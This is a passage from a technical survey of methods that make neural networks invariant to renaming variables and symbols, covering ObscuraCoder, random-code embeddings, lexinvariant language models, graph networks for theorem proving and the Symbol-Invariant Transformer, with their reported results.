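**ObscuraCoder** applied a similar idea to models that write code from left to right. Paul and colleagues made about 55 million pairs of original and obscured files in seven programming languages. They varied the share of hidden names but capped it at 90% so that some clues always remained. In about a quarter of the files, they also hid the names of imported libraries, which stops the code from working but makes the model infer which library is needed.

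The models learned to translate in both directions, from original to obscured code and back. They also trained on obscured code by itself, whereas DOBF learns to predict only the list of names. Each ObscuraCoder model had an ordinary counterpart of the same size, trained on the same amount of text (272 billion tokens). Here are the results for the largest pair, with 2.8 billion parameters, on writing code that passes its tests at the first attempt:

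| Test | Ordinary model | ObscuraCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variable renamed, plausible name | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| Variable renamed, neutral name | 15.0% | 23.3% |
| Variable renamed, random string | 25.8% | 38.1% |
| `for` and `while` loops exchanged | 34.1% | 44.9% |
| Operands swapped | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| Useless code inserted | 10.2% | 17.0% |
| Unaltered problems, five languages | 16.7% | 23.6% |

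The gains are large, but they don't show that ObscuraCoder relies less on names. It improved by 8 to 12 points when a variable was renamed and by 7 to 11 when the names stayed the same and other parts of the code changed. It also improved on unaltered problems, which come from a different test with different prompts. The simplest explanation is that the training made the model better at programming in general. Testing whether it also made the model less sensitive to names would require comparing scores on the same prompts with and without renaming.

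Part of the gain may also come from variety. The ordinary model was trained on its collection of source code twice, while ObscuraCoder was trained on much of that code in obscured forms. But variety probably isn't the whole explanation. Paul and colleagues also trained a version of DOBF on the same amount of text, and at the largest size it averaged 29.1% on the six kinds of altered code in the table, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary model and 36.0% for ObscuraCoder. At the smallest size, the DOBF and ObscuraCoder models scored about the same.

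Paul and colleagues also tried adding the translation training to finished ordinary models, but it barely helped. The largest model's average on altered code rose from 26.2% to 26.9%, and the smallest model's fell. They conclude that a model needs this training early on. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, because the finished models got only 8 billion tokens of this training, while ObscuraCoder got 88 billion tokens of pairs and obscured code.

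### Attempts to suppress the effect of false names

Shen and colleagues also used the code summaries in Face/Off to test whether prompts or further training could reduce the harm from misleading names.

Researchers tried two kinds of prompt on large models, separately and together. One contained examples of renamed code with correct summaries. The other contained a warning that the names might have been altered and an instruction to replace them with neutral ones before answering. Neither made much difference to summaries of code with its original names, but several scores improved when the names were misleading.

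GPT-3.5-turbo had scored 18.75 on code with the original names and 12.76 on code with misleading ones. The best prompt brought the second score close to 14.08, the model's score with similar names, which closed at most about a fifth of the gap. Asking the model to ignore the names therefore worked less well here than making them anonymous, which gave a score of 14.97 and can be done with a few lines of ordinary software. However, making the names anonymous would have lowered the score by almost four points on code whose names were accurate.

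For smaller models, Shen and colleagues changed the data for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They used the original programs, anonymous versions, or an equal mix of the two:

| Model | Training names | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| | Anonymous | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
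| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| | Anonymous | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| | Anonymous | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training on anonymous code roughly halved the gap in summary scores between code with original names and code with misleading ones, from 9.66 to 4.66 points for CodeBERT, 10.95 to 5.90 for CodeT5 and 9.91 to 4.78 for DeepSeek-Coder. Between a fifth and a third of this narrowing occurred because the models summarised code with its original names less well. Even a model that was never misled would show some gap, because summaries that reuse words from accurate names score higher.

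With mixed training, the models kept most or all of their skill with original names and handled anonymous code as well as the models trained only on it, but they gained less than one point with misleading names. The gap between anonymous and misleading names widened in all three models, from 3.9 to 5.5 points for CodeBERT, even though neither kind of name helps to describe the program.

This makes sense given the mixed training data. Half the programs had no meaningful names, so the models learned to manage without them. But the meaningful names that remained were as reliable as in ordinary code, so nothing taught the models to rely on them less. Shen and colleagues chose not to train on misleading names because names taken from random programs have no stable pattern to learn. Random renaming is meant to remove such patterns, so training on real names assigned at random would be an obvious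 next experiment.

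## Representing a variable without a learned vector for its name

Canonical renaming replaces the original names with new ones such as `var0` and `var1`, but the network still learns a separate vector for each new name. A better representation would give `a` and `b` different vectors whenever both occur in a formula, without any learned parameters specific to either name.

Researchers have tried to make neural networks invariant to variable renaming by giving variables random codes, identifying a variable through its place in a graph, and building the invariance into a transformer.

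### Embeddings with a shared part and a random part

Işık and colleagues split each embedding in two. The first part is learned, and all interchangeable tokens share it. The second is a random code that differs from one token to the next. Operators and other tokens with a fixed meaning have their own learned part, followed by zeros. The LTL model that they tested on larger sets of propositions had 123 learned numbers and five random ones per token:

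| Token | 123 learned numbers | Five more numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ∧ | its own vector, ℓ₁ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| X | its own vector, ℓ₂ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a | the shared vector, α | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| b | the shared vector, α | −1, −1, 1, −1, 1 |

With n fixed tokens and m interchangeable ones, the whole embedding matrix is

```
        ℓ1   0
        ...
U  =    ℓn   0
        α    β1
        ...
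        α    βm
```

where β1 to βm are the codes. (The network also rescales the rows, as explained below.)

The software draws new codes at every training step. Suppose the network starts to learn that the proposition with the code 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 is usually true. At the next step, that code probably belongs to another proposition or to none, so the rule no longer helps. Comparing codes still helps, because two positions with the same code always hold the same proposition.

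Training updates the shared vector α using every proposition in every example, so the network doesn't have to learn what a proposition is separately for a, b and c. To add a proposition after training, the software only has to draw another code.

Işık and colleagues tried three ways of drawing the codes:

| Each number in the code is | Different codes with five numbers |
|---|---|
| drawn from a normal distribution | no fixed limit |
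| −1, 0 or 1, but not all 0 | 3⁵ − 1 = 242 |
| −1 or 1 | 2⁵ = 32 |

If the software drew ten codes independently from the 32 in the last row, at least two would match about 79% of the time, and the network couldn't distinguish those propositions. It therefore draws ten different whole numbers from 0 to 31 and converts their binary digits into codes. For example, 22 is 10110 in binary, which gives the code for a in the table above, and 5 is 00101, which gives the code for b. The researchers skip this step for codes longer than 32 numbers because repeats are very unlikely.

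None of the three methods was clearly the best. Işık and colleagues trained 277 models to copy strings, then tested them on longer strings with more distinct letters, and the results varied widely even between similar models. The length of the code had almost no correlation with the error, but it limits how many variables a model can handle. A code of five binary values can distinguish at most 32 propositions, so the model's designers have to decide before training how many it might need.

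### How the network writes a name

The network must also be able to write a and b in its answer. Işık and colleagues use the matrix U for the output as well, to score each possible next token, a technique called *weight tying*. An ordinary model can have a separate learned vector for scoring each token, but that wouldn't work here because a learned vector for a couldn't contain a code that changes at every step.

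Let v be the network's final vector at some point in the answer. Split it into v₁, its first 123 numbers, and v₂, its last five. The score of the proposition with code βᵢ is then proportional to

v₁·α + v₂·βᵢ

The first term is the same for every proposition, so it affects only whether a proposition comes next. The second term determines which proposition it is. To write b, the network has to carry b's current code from the input to v₂, and this works the same way for a code it has never processed before.

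### Why the two parts need the same size

The software scales each part to length 1 before joining them, because otherwise either part can dominate the other. The code for a has length √5, or about 2.2. If α grew to length 10 during training, the embeddings of a and b in the table would have a cosine similarity of (100 − 1)/(100 + 5) = 0.94, and the network could hardly tell them apart. If α shrank to length 0.1, the embeddings would contain almost nothing to mark a and b as propositions. With both parts at length 1, the similarity is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

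This step was essential for the logic problems. When models trained on formulae with at most five propositions were tested on formulae with up to ten, removing it cut accuracy from 90.76% to 29.53% for LTL and from 77.70% to 14.12% for propositional logic. In copying, however, models with this step made slightly more errors, though the correlation across the 277 models was weak (0.10). Perhaps balance matters less in copying because almost every token is interchangeable, which leaves little for α to represent.

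The software also scales each complete row of U, and the vector v, to length 1. Each score is then the cosine of an angle and lies between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for confident predictions. With 20 possible tokens, even a score of 1 for the right token and −1 for all the others would give the right one a probability of only 28%. Işık and colleagues therefore use a method called AdaCos, which multiplies the scores by a factor that adapts during training, up to a maximum of 100. Without AdaCos, accuracy on LTL fell to 81.45%, while accuracy on propositional logic hardly changed.

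Random codes add little computing time. Training an LTL model with them took 2 hours 29 minutes, 13% longer than the 2 hours 12 minutes for an ordinary model. Training with random renaming took 2 hours 33 minutes. When the trained model is in use, preparing the codes takes 0.0003 seconds, while a single pass through the network takes 0.206 seconds for a batch of 768 problems. The number of learned parameters stays the same however many names there are. But the method can't simply be added to an existing language model, because it changes the embeddings so much that the model needs training from scratch.

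### What random codes guarantee

Random codes make a model equivariant on average, but not necessarily for any particular set of codes.

Let c be an assignment of codes to names, and let M_c(x) be the model's answer to x with those codes. Take the formula a ∨ b and let f swap a and b, so that f(x) is b ∨ a. Suppose c gives a code 22 and b code 5. The network receives b ∨ a as "5 or 22". It would receive exactly the same vectors for a ∨ b if a had code 5 and b had code 22. Its computation is identical in the two cases, and the only difference is which names the software attaches to the codes in the answer. In general,

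M_c(f(x)) = f(M_c′(x))

where c′ gives each name t the code that c gives to f(t).

The software is just as likely to draw c′ as c, so M(f(x)) and f(M(x)) have the same distribution over draws, even if the network is untrained. For example, if the model makes a true in 70% of draws when solving a ∨ b, it makes b true in 70% of draws when solving b ∨ a.

A single draw has no such guarantee because c and c′ are different assignments. Suppose the network sets to true whichever proposition has a code that starts with 1. With the codes above, it sets a to true in both a ∨ b and b ∨ a, whereas an equivariant model would switch to b in the second formula. Both answers are correct here, but on a harder formula, one assignment of codes might lead to a right answer and another to a wrong one.

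Averaging the model's predictions over all assignments would restore exact equivariance, but with 32 codes there are 32 × 31 × 30 = 29,760 ways to assign codes to three propositions. Işık and Li give the lack of guaranteed equivariance as a drawback of random codes.

In practice the effect of the draw can be small, at least in good models. Işık and colleagues tested one of their best copying models with ten sets of codes. Its average error ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 edits per string, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Weaker models varied more. The standard deviation between draws was 1.73 edits across all 277 models and 0.74 for the best tenth.

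For the logic experiments, the researchers drew ten sets of codes, measured the model's loss on the test problems with each, and kept the set with the median loss. The median gives a fair idea of typical performance, but not of how badly the model might do with an unlucky set. With the codes fixed this way, an LTL model had an alpha-covariance of about 0.98 on problems like those in its training data, so its answers still occasionally depended on the names.

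Combining random codes with canonical renaming would guarantee that renaming variables never changes the answer. After training, the software could draw one list of codes and assign them to names in order of first appearance. Because the codes changed constantly during training, the network would not have learned what first variables tend to be like. But reordering the clauses of a formula could still change the answer, as it can with canonical renaming alone.

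### Language models in which every token is random

Işık and colleagues randomise only the interchangeable tokens. In *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023), Huang, Zelikman and colleagues had already randomised every token. A language model is *lexinvariant* if it gives a text the same probability after any one-to-one replacement of its symbols. For example, it must give "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability.

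Each token gets a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The vector stays the same throughout one training text and is redrawn for the next. As in the LTL models, the model uses the same vectors for input and output. The proof of invariance is also much the same, and applies to the average over all possible vectors, not to a single draw.

Such a model isn't told which symbol is the letter e, but it can infer this from patterns in the text and use it to make predictions. Huang and colleagues give the example of a language with only two possible texts, `babbbb` and `ababab`. After `aba`, a lexinvariant model gives a and b equal chances of coming next, because it could be reading the start of `ababab` or the start of `babbbb` with the letters swapped. After `abab`, the next letter must be a, because the text could only be a swapped version of `babbbb` if `babbbb` started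 with `baba`, and it doesn't.

They also prove that this works for any language, given enough text. For a vocabulary of d tokens, the average difference between the predictions of an ideal lexinvariant model and the true probabilities is probably below ε once the text is longer than about

d/ε⁴

tokens, leaving out logarithmic factors. The required length grows roughly in proportion to the vocabulary, and halving the allowed error multiplies it by 16.

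In experiments with 150-million-parameter transformers that read text one character at a time, the lexinvariant model reached a perplexity of 3.38 after 511 characters, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely characters. The gap was much larger near the start of a text, and it shrank faster on computer code than on Wikipedia articles, probably because code is more regular.

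The model seems to work out what the symbols stand for. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to read the real letter from the model's internal vectors as it processed text in a substitution cipher. By the end of a passage, the probe's predictions about the cipher were 99.6% correct on average. In one text they replaced every b with z, which produced words like "zat" and "zackward". The probe's predictions for z at first included several plausible letters, among them b, h and c, but had settled on b by the end.

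Lexinvariant models were much better than ordinary models at tasks with arbitrary symbols. In one task, the model gets a list of pairs, such as A→2 and C→4, and has to complete C→. After training on a large mixed collection of text, the character-level lexinvariant model was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the ordinary model. When the models had to follow examples showing how to rearrange symbols, the scores were 59.4% and 27.7%.

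But Huang and colleagues consider full lexinvariance far too strong for most practical uses. A text of 512 tokens can contain only a small part of a 32,000-token vocabulary, so the model can't work out from the text what most of the vocabulary means. Likewise, it makes sense for a model of LTL to keep learned vectors for ∧ and X, because their meanings never change and the model would otherwise have to infer them needlessly in every formula.

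A compromise is to randomise only some of the tokens in each text. Huang and colleagues randomised each token with a probability of 20%. On tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, the resulting model was 25% more likely to do better than an ordinary model of similar size than to do worse. They offer this as an illustration, not as a method for building better models.

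### One graph node for each variable

A variable doesn't need a code if the network's input directly shows which places the variable occupies. *Graph neural networks* make this possible. They take a set of *nodes* joined by *edges*, give each node a vector, and repeatedly update that vector using the vectors of neighbouring nodes.

*Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, the study in which formula trees with every variable renamed to VAR performed poorly, also introduced a network called FormulaNet that avoids the problem. Take the formula

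∀x ∃y (P(x) ∧ Q(x, y))

which means that for every x there is some y such that P holds for x and Q holds for x and y. Ordinary software turns it into a graph in four steps:

1. It parses the formula into a tree, with separate nodes for the two occurrences of x.
2. It adds an edge from each quantifier (∀ or ∃) to every occurrence of its variable.
3. It merges the occurrences of each variable into one node.
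4. It replaces the variable's name with VAR.

The graph has seven nodes: ∀, ∃, ∧, P, Q and two labelled VAR. The node that used to be x has edges from ∀, P and Q, and the one that used to be y has edges from ∃ and Q. Replacing x and y with any other two names would produce the same graph, so the network's output is guaranteed to stay exactly the same without any averaging. Unlike the trees, the graph keeps different variables distinct, because each has its own node.

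Both VAR nodes start with the same vector. In each round of *message passing*, FormulaNet's simpler version updates the vector x_v of every node v to

F_P( x_v + (1/d_v) [ Σ F_I(x_u, x_v) + Σ F_O(x_v, x_w) ] )

The first sum is over the nodes u with an edge to v, the second is over the nodes w that v has an edge to, and d_v is the total number of these edges. F_I, F_O and F_P are small trained neural networks shared by all nodes in the graph, so none of their parameters are specific to one variable.

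To follow one round by hand, suppose F_I simply passes on the label of the neighbour and F_P changes nothing. The VAR nodes have no outgoing edges, so the second sum is empty. After the round, their vectors contain

| Label | Node that was x | Node that was y |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | 1 | 1 |
| ∀ | 1/3 | 0 |
| ∃ | 0 | 1/2 |
| P | 1/3 | 0 |
| Q | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The two variables now have different vectors because they have different roles. A second round would bring each variable information from further away, because its neighbours' vectors already include what they received in the first. Variables with exactly the same role always keep identical vectors. After the last round, the network combines all the node vectors into one vector for the formula by taking the largest value in each dimension.

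The simple version of FormulaNet can't distinguish formulas that differ only in the order of arguments. For example, ∀x ∃y Q(x, y) and ∀x ∃y Q(y, x) have the same nodes and edges, but if Q(x, y) means "x loves y", the first formula means that everyone loves someone and the second that everyone is loved by someone. The full version therefore adds terms for pairs of arguments. It uses one small network to update a node that comes first in a pair, another for a node that comes second, and a third for the function that has them as arguments.

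On HolStep, a dataset for predicting whether a known statement will be useful for proving another, FormulaNet reached 90.3% accuracy. The best earlier method, which treated formulae as sequences, reached 83%, and guessing gives 50%. FormulaNet's graphs also make it easier to relate distant parts of a formula, so invariance to renaming may account for only part of the gain.

### Functions without names

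FormulaNet removes only the names of variables. It has fixed vectors for 1,906 constants and functions from its training data and treats any new one as UNKNOWN. This is reasonable when all the problems come from one mathematical library, where a name keeps its meaning. In other collections the same name can mean different things, as *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) points out for TPTP, a library of problems for theorem-proving software. Each TPTP problem defines its own symbols, so two problems that both use `f` do so only by coincidence.

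*Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2019) describes a network that represents symbols without learned vectors for their names. It takes a set of *clauses*, each made up of alternatives joined by "or", and builds one graph with nodes for the clauses, their parts, and the function and predicate symbols. Each symbol has a single node connected to the places where it occurs, so the network has to infer what the symbol does from those occurrences. The order of the alternatives in a clause makes no difference, as it should, since A ∨ B means the same as B ∨ A. The order of a function's arguments does matter, but the graph captures it only in part.

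The survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024) describes a graph network that ignores symbol names as apparently the strongest method at the time for choosing useful facts. It bases this on a large comparison using the Mizar library of formal mathematics.

A theorem prover creates new clauses as it works, and running a graph network on the whole problem each time would be slow. Processing each clause separately is faster, but if the symbols have no names, the graphs for P(c) and R(d) look the same, and nothing shows that the c in one clause is the same symbol as the c in another.

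*An Ensemble Approach for Automated Theorem Proving* (2023) solves this by running the network once on the whole problem before the proof search begins. This gives each symbol a vector that depends on its use throughout the problem but not on its name. The graph of each later clause starts from these vectors, so the same symbol has the same starting vector in every clause. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* also runs a graph network only once, then uses networks that need less compute to build each new clause's vector from the vectors of its parts.

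Graphs can also avoid the problem that a deterministic, exactly equivariant model can't introduce a new name. *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge* (2024) presents a large collection of formal mathematics as a graph without identifiers. When a model working with it adds a new assumption to a proof, it adds an object without choosing a name. If the proof software requires a name, any unused one will do, because the name is never part of the model's input. Not having to choose names also leaves the model with far fewer possible actions at each step.

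However, using a graph doesn't by itself make a network invariant to renaming. In *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean* (2025), each node represents a whole mathematical statement and starts with a vector that a language model computed from the statement's text. That text includes the names, so they can influence everything the graph network computes.

### A transformer with built-in invariance

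Graph networks need a parser for their input, and most current language models are transformers. In *Renamer*, Ankner, Renda and Carbin (2023) therefore looked for a way to make a transformer itself invariant to renaming. They found that ordinary transformers did not become invariant even when trained on tasks whose answers never depended on names.

They tested their architecture, Renamer, on imitating a CPU simulator, a program that models how a processor behaves. Renda (2024), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, explains the reasoning behind this kind of design. A neural network trained on examples of a program's inputs and outputs can replace that program, for instance to get results faster. If the program treats inputs that differ only in their names alike, the network's designers can build in the same property from the start. The network loses nothing by ignoring names,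 because the program's behaviour doesn't depend on them.

Renamer's error was between 24.79% and 52.8% lower than an ordinary transformer's. An error of 10% would fall to between 4.7% and 7.5%. Işık and Li note that Renamer is provably invariant and, unlike random codes, doesn't rely on chance. But it wasn't designed to handle new names added after training, which was the main purpose of random codes.

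## Transformers that keep one copy of the computation per symbol

*Names Don't Matter*, by Işık and Li, introduces the Symbol-Invariant Transformer. Like Renamer, it is exactly equivariant, and like models that use random codes, it accepts new names after training. It runs the same computation once for each interchangeable token in the input. Each copy, called a *stream*, marks one of these tokens and treats all the others alike.

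### Marking one name at a time

The network learns a vector for each token with a fixed meaning, such as ∧ or 1. The interchangeable tokens share only two vectors, the *actual* vector A and the *placeholder* vector P. Each stream uses A wherever its own token occurs and P wherever any other interchangeable token occurs.

Take the formula a xor b, which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. With the operator first, the input is `xor a b`. It contains two interchangeable tokens and therefore gets two streams:

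| Stream | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | xor | A | P |
| b | xor | P | A |

The network's input no longer contains the letters themselves. The software only records which stream belongs to which letter and where that letter occurs.

A formula with ten propositions gets ten streams, but they all use the same two vectors, A and P, so the number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of names. Every training formula with at least two propositions trains both vectors, whereas canonical renaming can't handle a tenth variable until it has a trained vector for `var9`.

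Streams keep different variables distinct, which a single shared embedding does not do. The formula a xor a has one stream, `xor A A`, while in a xor b, the stream for a is `xor A P`.

### Sharing information between streams

A single stream doesn't show whether the other variables are the same as each other. For example, the stream for a is A ∨ (P xor P) for both a ∨ (b xor c) and a ∨ (b xor b). Since b xor b is always false, a must be true to satisfy the second formula, but it can be true or false in the first. Only the other streams differ between the two formulas.

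The network therefore has to combine the streams. It has an *encoder*, which processes the formula, and a *decoder*, which writes the answer. Each encoder layer has three steps:

1. Each stream applies self-attention separately, so its positions exchange information only with one another.
2. The network combines the streams into one *shared view*, and every stream attends to it.
3. A small feed-forward network processes each position of each stream.

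All streams use the same weights. To build the shared view G, let H_t[j] be the vector at position j in the stream for token t, and let S be the number of streams. Then

- G[j] = H_t[j] if position j holds the interchangeable token t;
- G[j] = the average of H_t[j] over all S streams if position j holds a fixed token.

For `xor a b`, this gives

| Position | Token | Vector in the shared view |
|---|---|---|
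| 1 | xor | (H_a[1] + H_b[1]) / 2 |
| 2 | a | H_a[2] |
| 3 | b | H_b[3] |

Using each token's own stream avoids diluting its vector. If the network instead averaged the streams at every position, then with ten streams, nine tenths of the vector for *a* would come from streams in which *a* is only a placeholder.

Without the streams, the shared view could not distinguish `a xor b` from `a xor a`. If the network built it directly from the embeddings, both formulas would become `xor A A`. But after the first step, the vector for `a` in `a xor b` contains information from a stream with a placeholder at position 3, so the two shared views can differ.

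In the longer example, the stream for a can now get the information it lacked from the stream for b, which contains P ∨ (A xor P) for a ∨ (b xor c) and P ∨ (A xor A) for a ∨ (b xor b).

### Writing the answer

The decoder writes one token at a time. It splits the answer so far into streams, just as the formula was split. Each decoder layer repeats the encoder's three steps and adds a fourth, *cross-attention*, before the feed-forward network. In cross-attention, each decoder stream gets information from the encoder by attending to the encoder stream for the same token.

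At the end, each stream scores the possible next tokens. Let z_t(v) be the score that the stream for t gives to the vector v. The network combines the scores as follows:

- the score of a fixed token v is the average of z_t(v) over all streams;
- the score of an interchangeable token t is z_t(A), from its own stream alone.

It discards the scores for P. Suppose that the streams for `xor a b` give these scores at the start of the answer:

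| Stream | Score for A | Score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| b | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The token `a` scores 4.0, `b` scores 1.5, and `1` scores the average, 0.3, so the model writes `a`. In the decoder, this `a` becomes `A` in the stream for `a` and `P` in the stream for `b`. Suppose the model then writes `1`, `b` and `0`, which gives the correct answer `a1b0`.

Now swap the names. The input is `xor b a`, and the streams are

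| Stream | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | xor | P | A |
| b | xor | A | P |

The streams for a and b have swapped contents but are otherwise unchanged, so b now scores 4.0 and a scores 1.5, while the score for 1 is still 0.3. The model writes `b1a0`, which is the original answer with the names swapped.

### Why this works for every renaming

The same reasoning proves that M(f(x)) = f(M(x)) for every alpha-renaming f. Let H_t be the stream for token t when the input is x, and let H′_t be the stream for t when the input is f(x).

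1. **Input.** A position holds f(t) in f(x) exactly when it holds t in x. The stream for f(t) in the renamed input therefore starts out the same as the stream for t in the original, so H′_f(t) = H_t.
2. **Steps within a stream.** These apply the same function to every stream, so H′_f(t) = H_t remains true.
3. **Shared view.** At a fixed token, the network averages the same vectors in a different order, which gives the same result. Where x holds t, the renamed input holds f(t), so the network uses H′_f(t), which equals H_t. The shared view is therefore identical for both inputs, and attending to it keeps H′_f(t) = H_t true.
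4. **Scores.** Fixed tokens get the same averages as before, and f(t) gets the score that t had.

So if the model writes the token u next for x, it writes f(u) next for f(x). The two partial answers still differ only by f, so the same argument applies to every later token.

The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds even for an untrained network. But it assumes exact arithmetic and a single highest-scoring token at each step. Computers round, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This rounding doesn't seem to matter in practice. For each of several numbers of propositions, Işık and Li tried every renaming of 1,000 test problems, and the alpha-covariance was always 1.

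If the input has no interchangeable tokens, the model uses a single stream with no A in it. The model can only output names that have a stream, so it can't introduce new ones.

### Removing parts of the network

The design has five attention steps. The encoder and the decoder each have self-attention within streams and attention to the shared view, and the fifth step is cross-attention. Işık and Li trained versions without some of these steps to find out which ones matter. The training formulae had at most 35 tokens and five propositions, while the test formulae had up to 50 tokens and ten propositions.

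| Version | Propositional logic | LTL |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 95.05% | 89.47% |
| No attention to the shared view in the encoder | 92.47% | 89.66% |
| No attention to the shared view in the decoder | 84.48% | 90.47% |
| No attention to the shared view in either | 72.35% | 84.13% |
| No self-attention within streams in the encoder | 91.44% | 87.53% |
| No self-attention within streams in the decoder | 46.55% | 21.13% |
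| Cross-attention only to the encoder's shared view | 28.51% | 20.93% |

In the last version, all the decoder streams attend to the encoder's shared view, instead of each attending to the encoder stream for its own token. This version has exactly as many parameters as the full one, so its size doesn't explain its failure.

**How the decoder loses track of symbols.** Consider a ∧ ¬b and its renamed version b ∧ ¬a. The encoder produces the same shared view for both formulas (step 3 of the proof). The decoder starts with no output, so its streams for a and b are identical. If both streams attend to the same shared view, they stay identical, and a and b get the same score.

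If the software breaks the tie by writing a, the stream for a then contains A and the stream for b contains P, so the decoder can tell them apart. But nothing connects the decoder's stream for a to the place where a occurs in the formula. The computation is therefore still the same for a ∧ ¬b and b ∧ ¬a, and the model writes the same value next for both. That value is wrong for one of them, because a has to be true in the first formula and false in the second.

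On propositional logic, this version solved 39.95% of a validation set with five propositions and 20.86% of one with ten, where there are more ways to confuse the propositions. The proof also doesn't cover this version's ties, because the answer then depends on how the software breaks them. When each decoder stream attends to its own encoder stream, exact ties would happen only by coincidence, because different tokens occupy different positions and so have different encoder streams.

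Adding attention to the encoder's shared view alongside the cross-attention within streams lowered accuracy slightly, to 92.66% on propositional logic and 89.16% on LTL.

Self-attention within the decoder's streams matters for a related reason. Without it, a stream can access earlier parts of the answer only through the shared view, where every proposition comes from the stream in which it was A. This makes it harder for the stream to detect whether its own token has already appeared. It could still do so indirectly, by comparing what the cross-attention has added to each vector, which may be why the model didn't fail completely on propositional logic.

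Removing attention to the shared view from both encoder and decoder lowered performance by almost 23 points on propositional logic and by about five on LTL. Işık and Li attribute the difference to the operators. The propositional formulae contain "exclusive or" and "if and only if", which make the value of one proposition depend on another, whereas the main difficulty in the LTL problems is keeping track of time.

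The shared view also matters more when a formula has more propositions. With two propositions, P can stand for only one of them, so each stream contains the whole formula. With ten, P stands for nine. On the propositional validation sets, removing the shared view reduced accuracy from 97.94% to 91.47% with five propositions and from 97.63% to 69.97% with ten.

Even then, the streams aren't completely separate. Take a ∨ (b xor b) again, and suppose the model has just written a. The stream for a can't determine that a must be true, but the stream for b can, so it can give 1 a high score, which raises the average. This may help explain why the model still solved most problems.

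The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance, since Işık and Li don't report how much the results vary between training runs. Dropping the shared view from the LTL decoder, for example, raised accuracy by only one point. They kept that version as their best LTL model because it did well on validation formulae with ten propositions, twice as many as in training. For new tasks, they recommend starting with all five steps.

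### Time and memory

Attention compares every position with every other, so an ordinary transformer makes about L² comparisons for a sequence of length L. With S streams, the cost is

O(SL²)

because each stream compares its L positions with one another, then with the L positions of the shared view. Ten streams of 50 tokens require 10 × 50² = 25,000 comparisons for each of these steps, compared with 2,500 for a single stream.

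On propositional logic, the average time per problem rose from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds as the number of propositions grew to ten, which is much less than a tenfold increase. The increase was probably this small because a GPU can process many streams in parallel and some of the time doesn't depend on the number of streams.

Memory use grew faster, rising from 1.9 to 3.9 GB for a batch of 64 problems when the LTL experiments went from five to ten propositions. For an ordinary transformer trained with ten propositions, it rose from 3.1 to 3.2 GB. The comparison slightly favours the streams, because the Symbol-Invariant Transformer used vectors half as long, with 64 numbers instead of 128. Işık and Li found that their model did well even at this size.

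At about 0.4 GB per extra stream, 100 variables would need around 40 GB for the same batch of short formulae. Programs and proofs can have hundreds of local variables and are often much longer than 50 tokens, so Işık and Li consider the approach too resource-intensive for them. Dropping some of the streams would save memory, but the choice must not depend on the names. Always dropping the stream for z, for example, would break the guarantee. Dropping streams according to where or how often their tokens occur could preserve the guarantee, because renaming changes neither.

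### Converting a trained transformer

Without the shared view, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer has no parameters that an ordinary transformer lacks. Işık and Li could therefore convert a trained model in three steps:

1. They used its embedding of one proposition, such as a, as the actual vector.
2. They used its embedding of another, such as b, as the placeholder vector.
3. They copied all the other parameters, then trained the model further.

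For a formula with two propositions, this produces inputs that the original model can already process. The two streams for a xor b become `xor a b` and `xor b a`. But with three propositions, the stream for a in a ∨ (b xor c) becomes a ∨ (b xor b), which means something different. The model therefore needs more training to learn that two placeholders may stand for different propositions.

One *epoch* is a single pass through the roughly 800,000 training examples. Training from scratch took at least 50 times as long. The table shows accuracy on the validation formulae with five propositions and on the larger test formulae:

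| Model | Propositional, five | Propositional, larger | LTL, five | LTL, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 95.57% | – | 97.96% | – |
| Converted, 1 epoch | 87.54% | 70.11% | 94.75% | 85.91% |
| Converted, 5 epochs | 90.55% | 71.35% | 95.12% | 85.88% |
| Same design, from scratch | 91.47% | 72.35% | 94.77% | 84.13% |

The original transformer has embeddings for only five propositions, so it has no scores on the larger formulae. Converting it made it exactly equivariant and let it handle up to ten propositions after very little extra training. But conversion also lowered its scores on the original five propositions, by 5 points on propositional logic and almost 3 on LTL.

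The converted models also lack the shared view, which helps so much on propositional logic. Adding it would require new weights, and Işık and Li don't report trying this. They tested the conversion only on small transformers trained to solve logic problems, although they describe it in a summary for general readers as a way to convert "an existing language model". They say the design also extends to models without a separate encoder, like most current language models, but all their experiments used an encoder and a decoder. The model collection *Symbol-Invariant Transformer* includes the converted models and all the versions with parts removed, so other researchers can check these results.

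### An axis for symbols

Grid puzzles have interchangeable symbols too. Swapping every 1 and 4 in a Sudoku swaps the 1s and 4s in its solution. *Recurrent reasoning models* are small networks that solve such puzzles by applying the same block many times to refine an internal state. Earlier ones, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, keep one vector per cell and learn a separate embedding for each digit. After training on 9×9 puzzles, they can't process a 16×16 puzzle, because the symbols from 10 to 16 have no embeddings.

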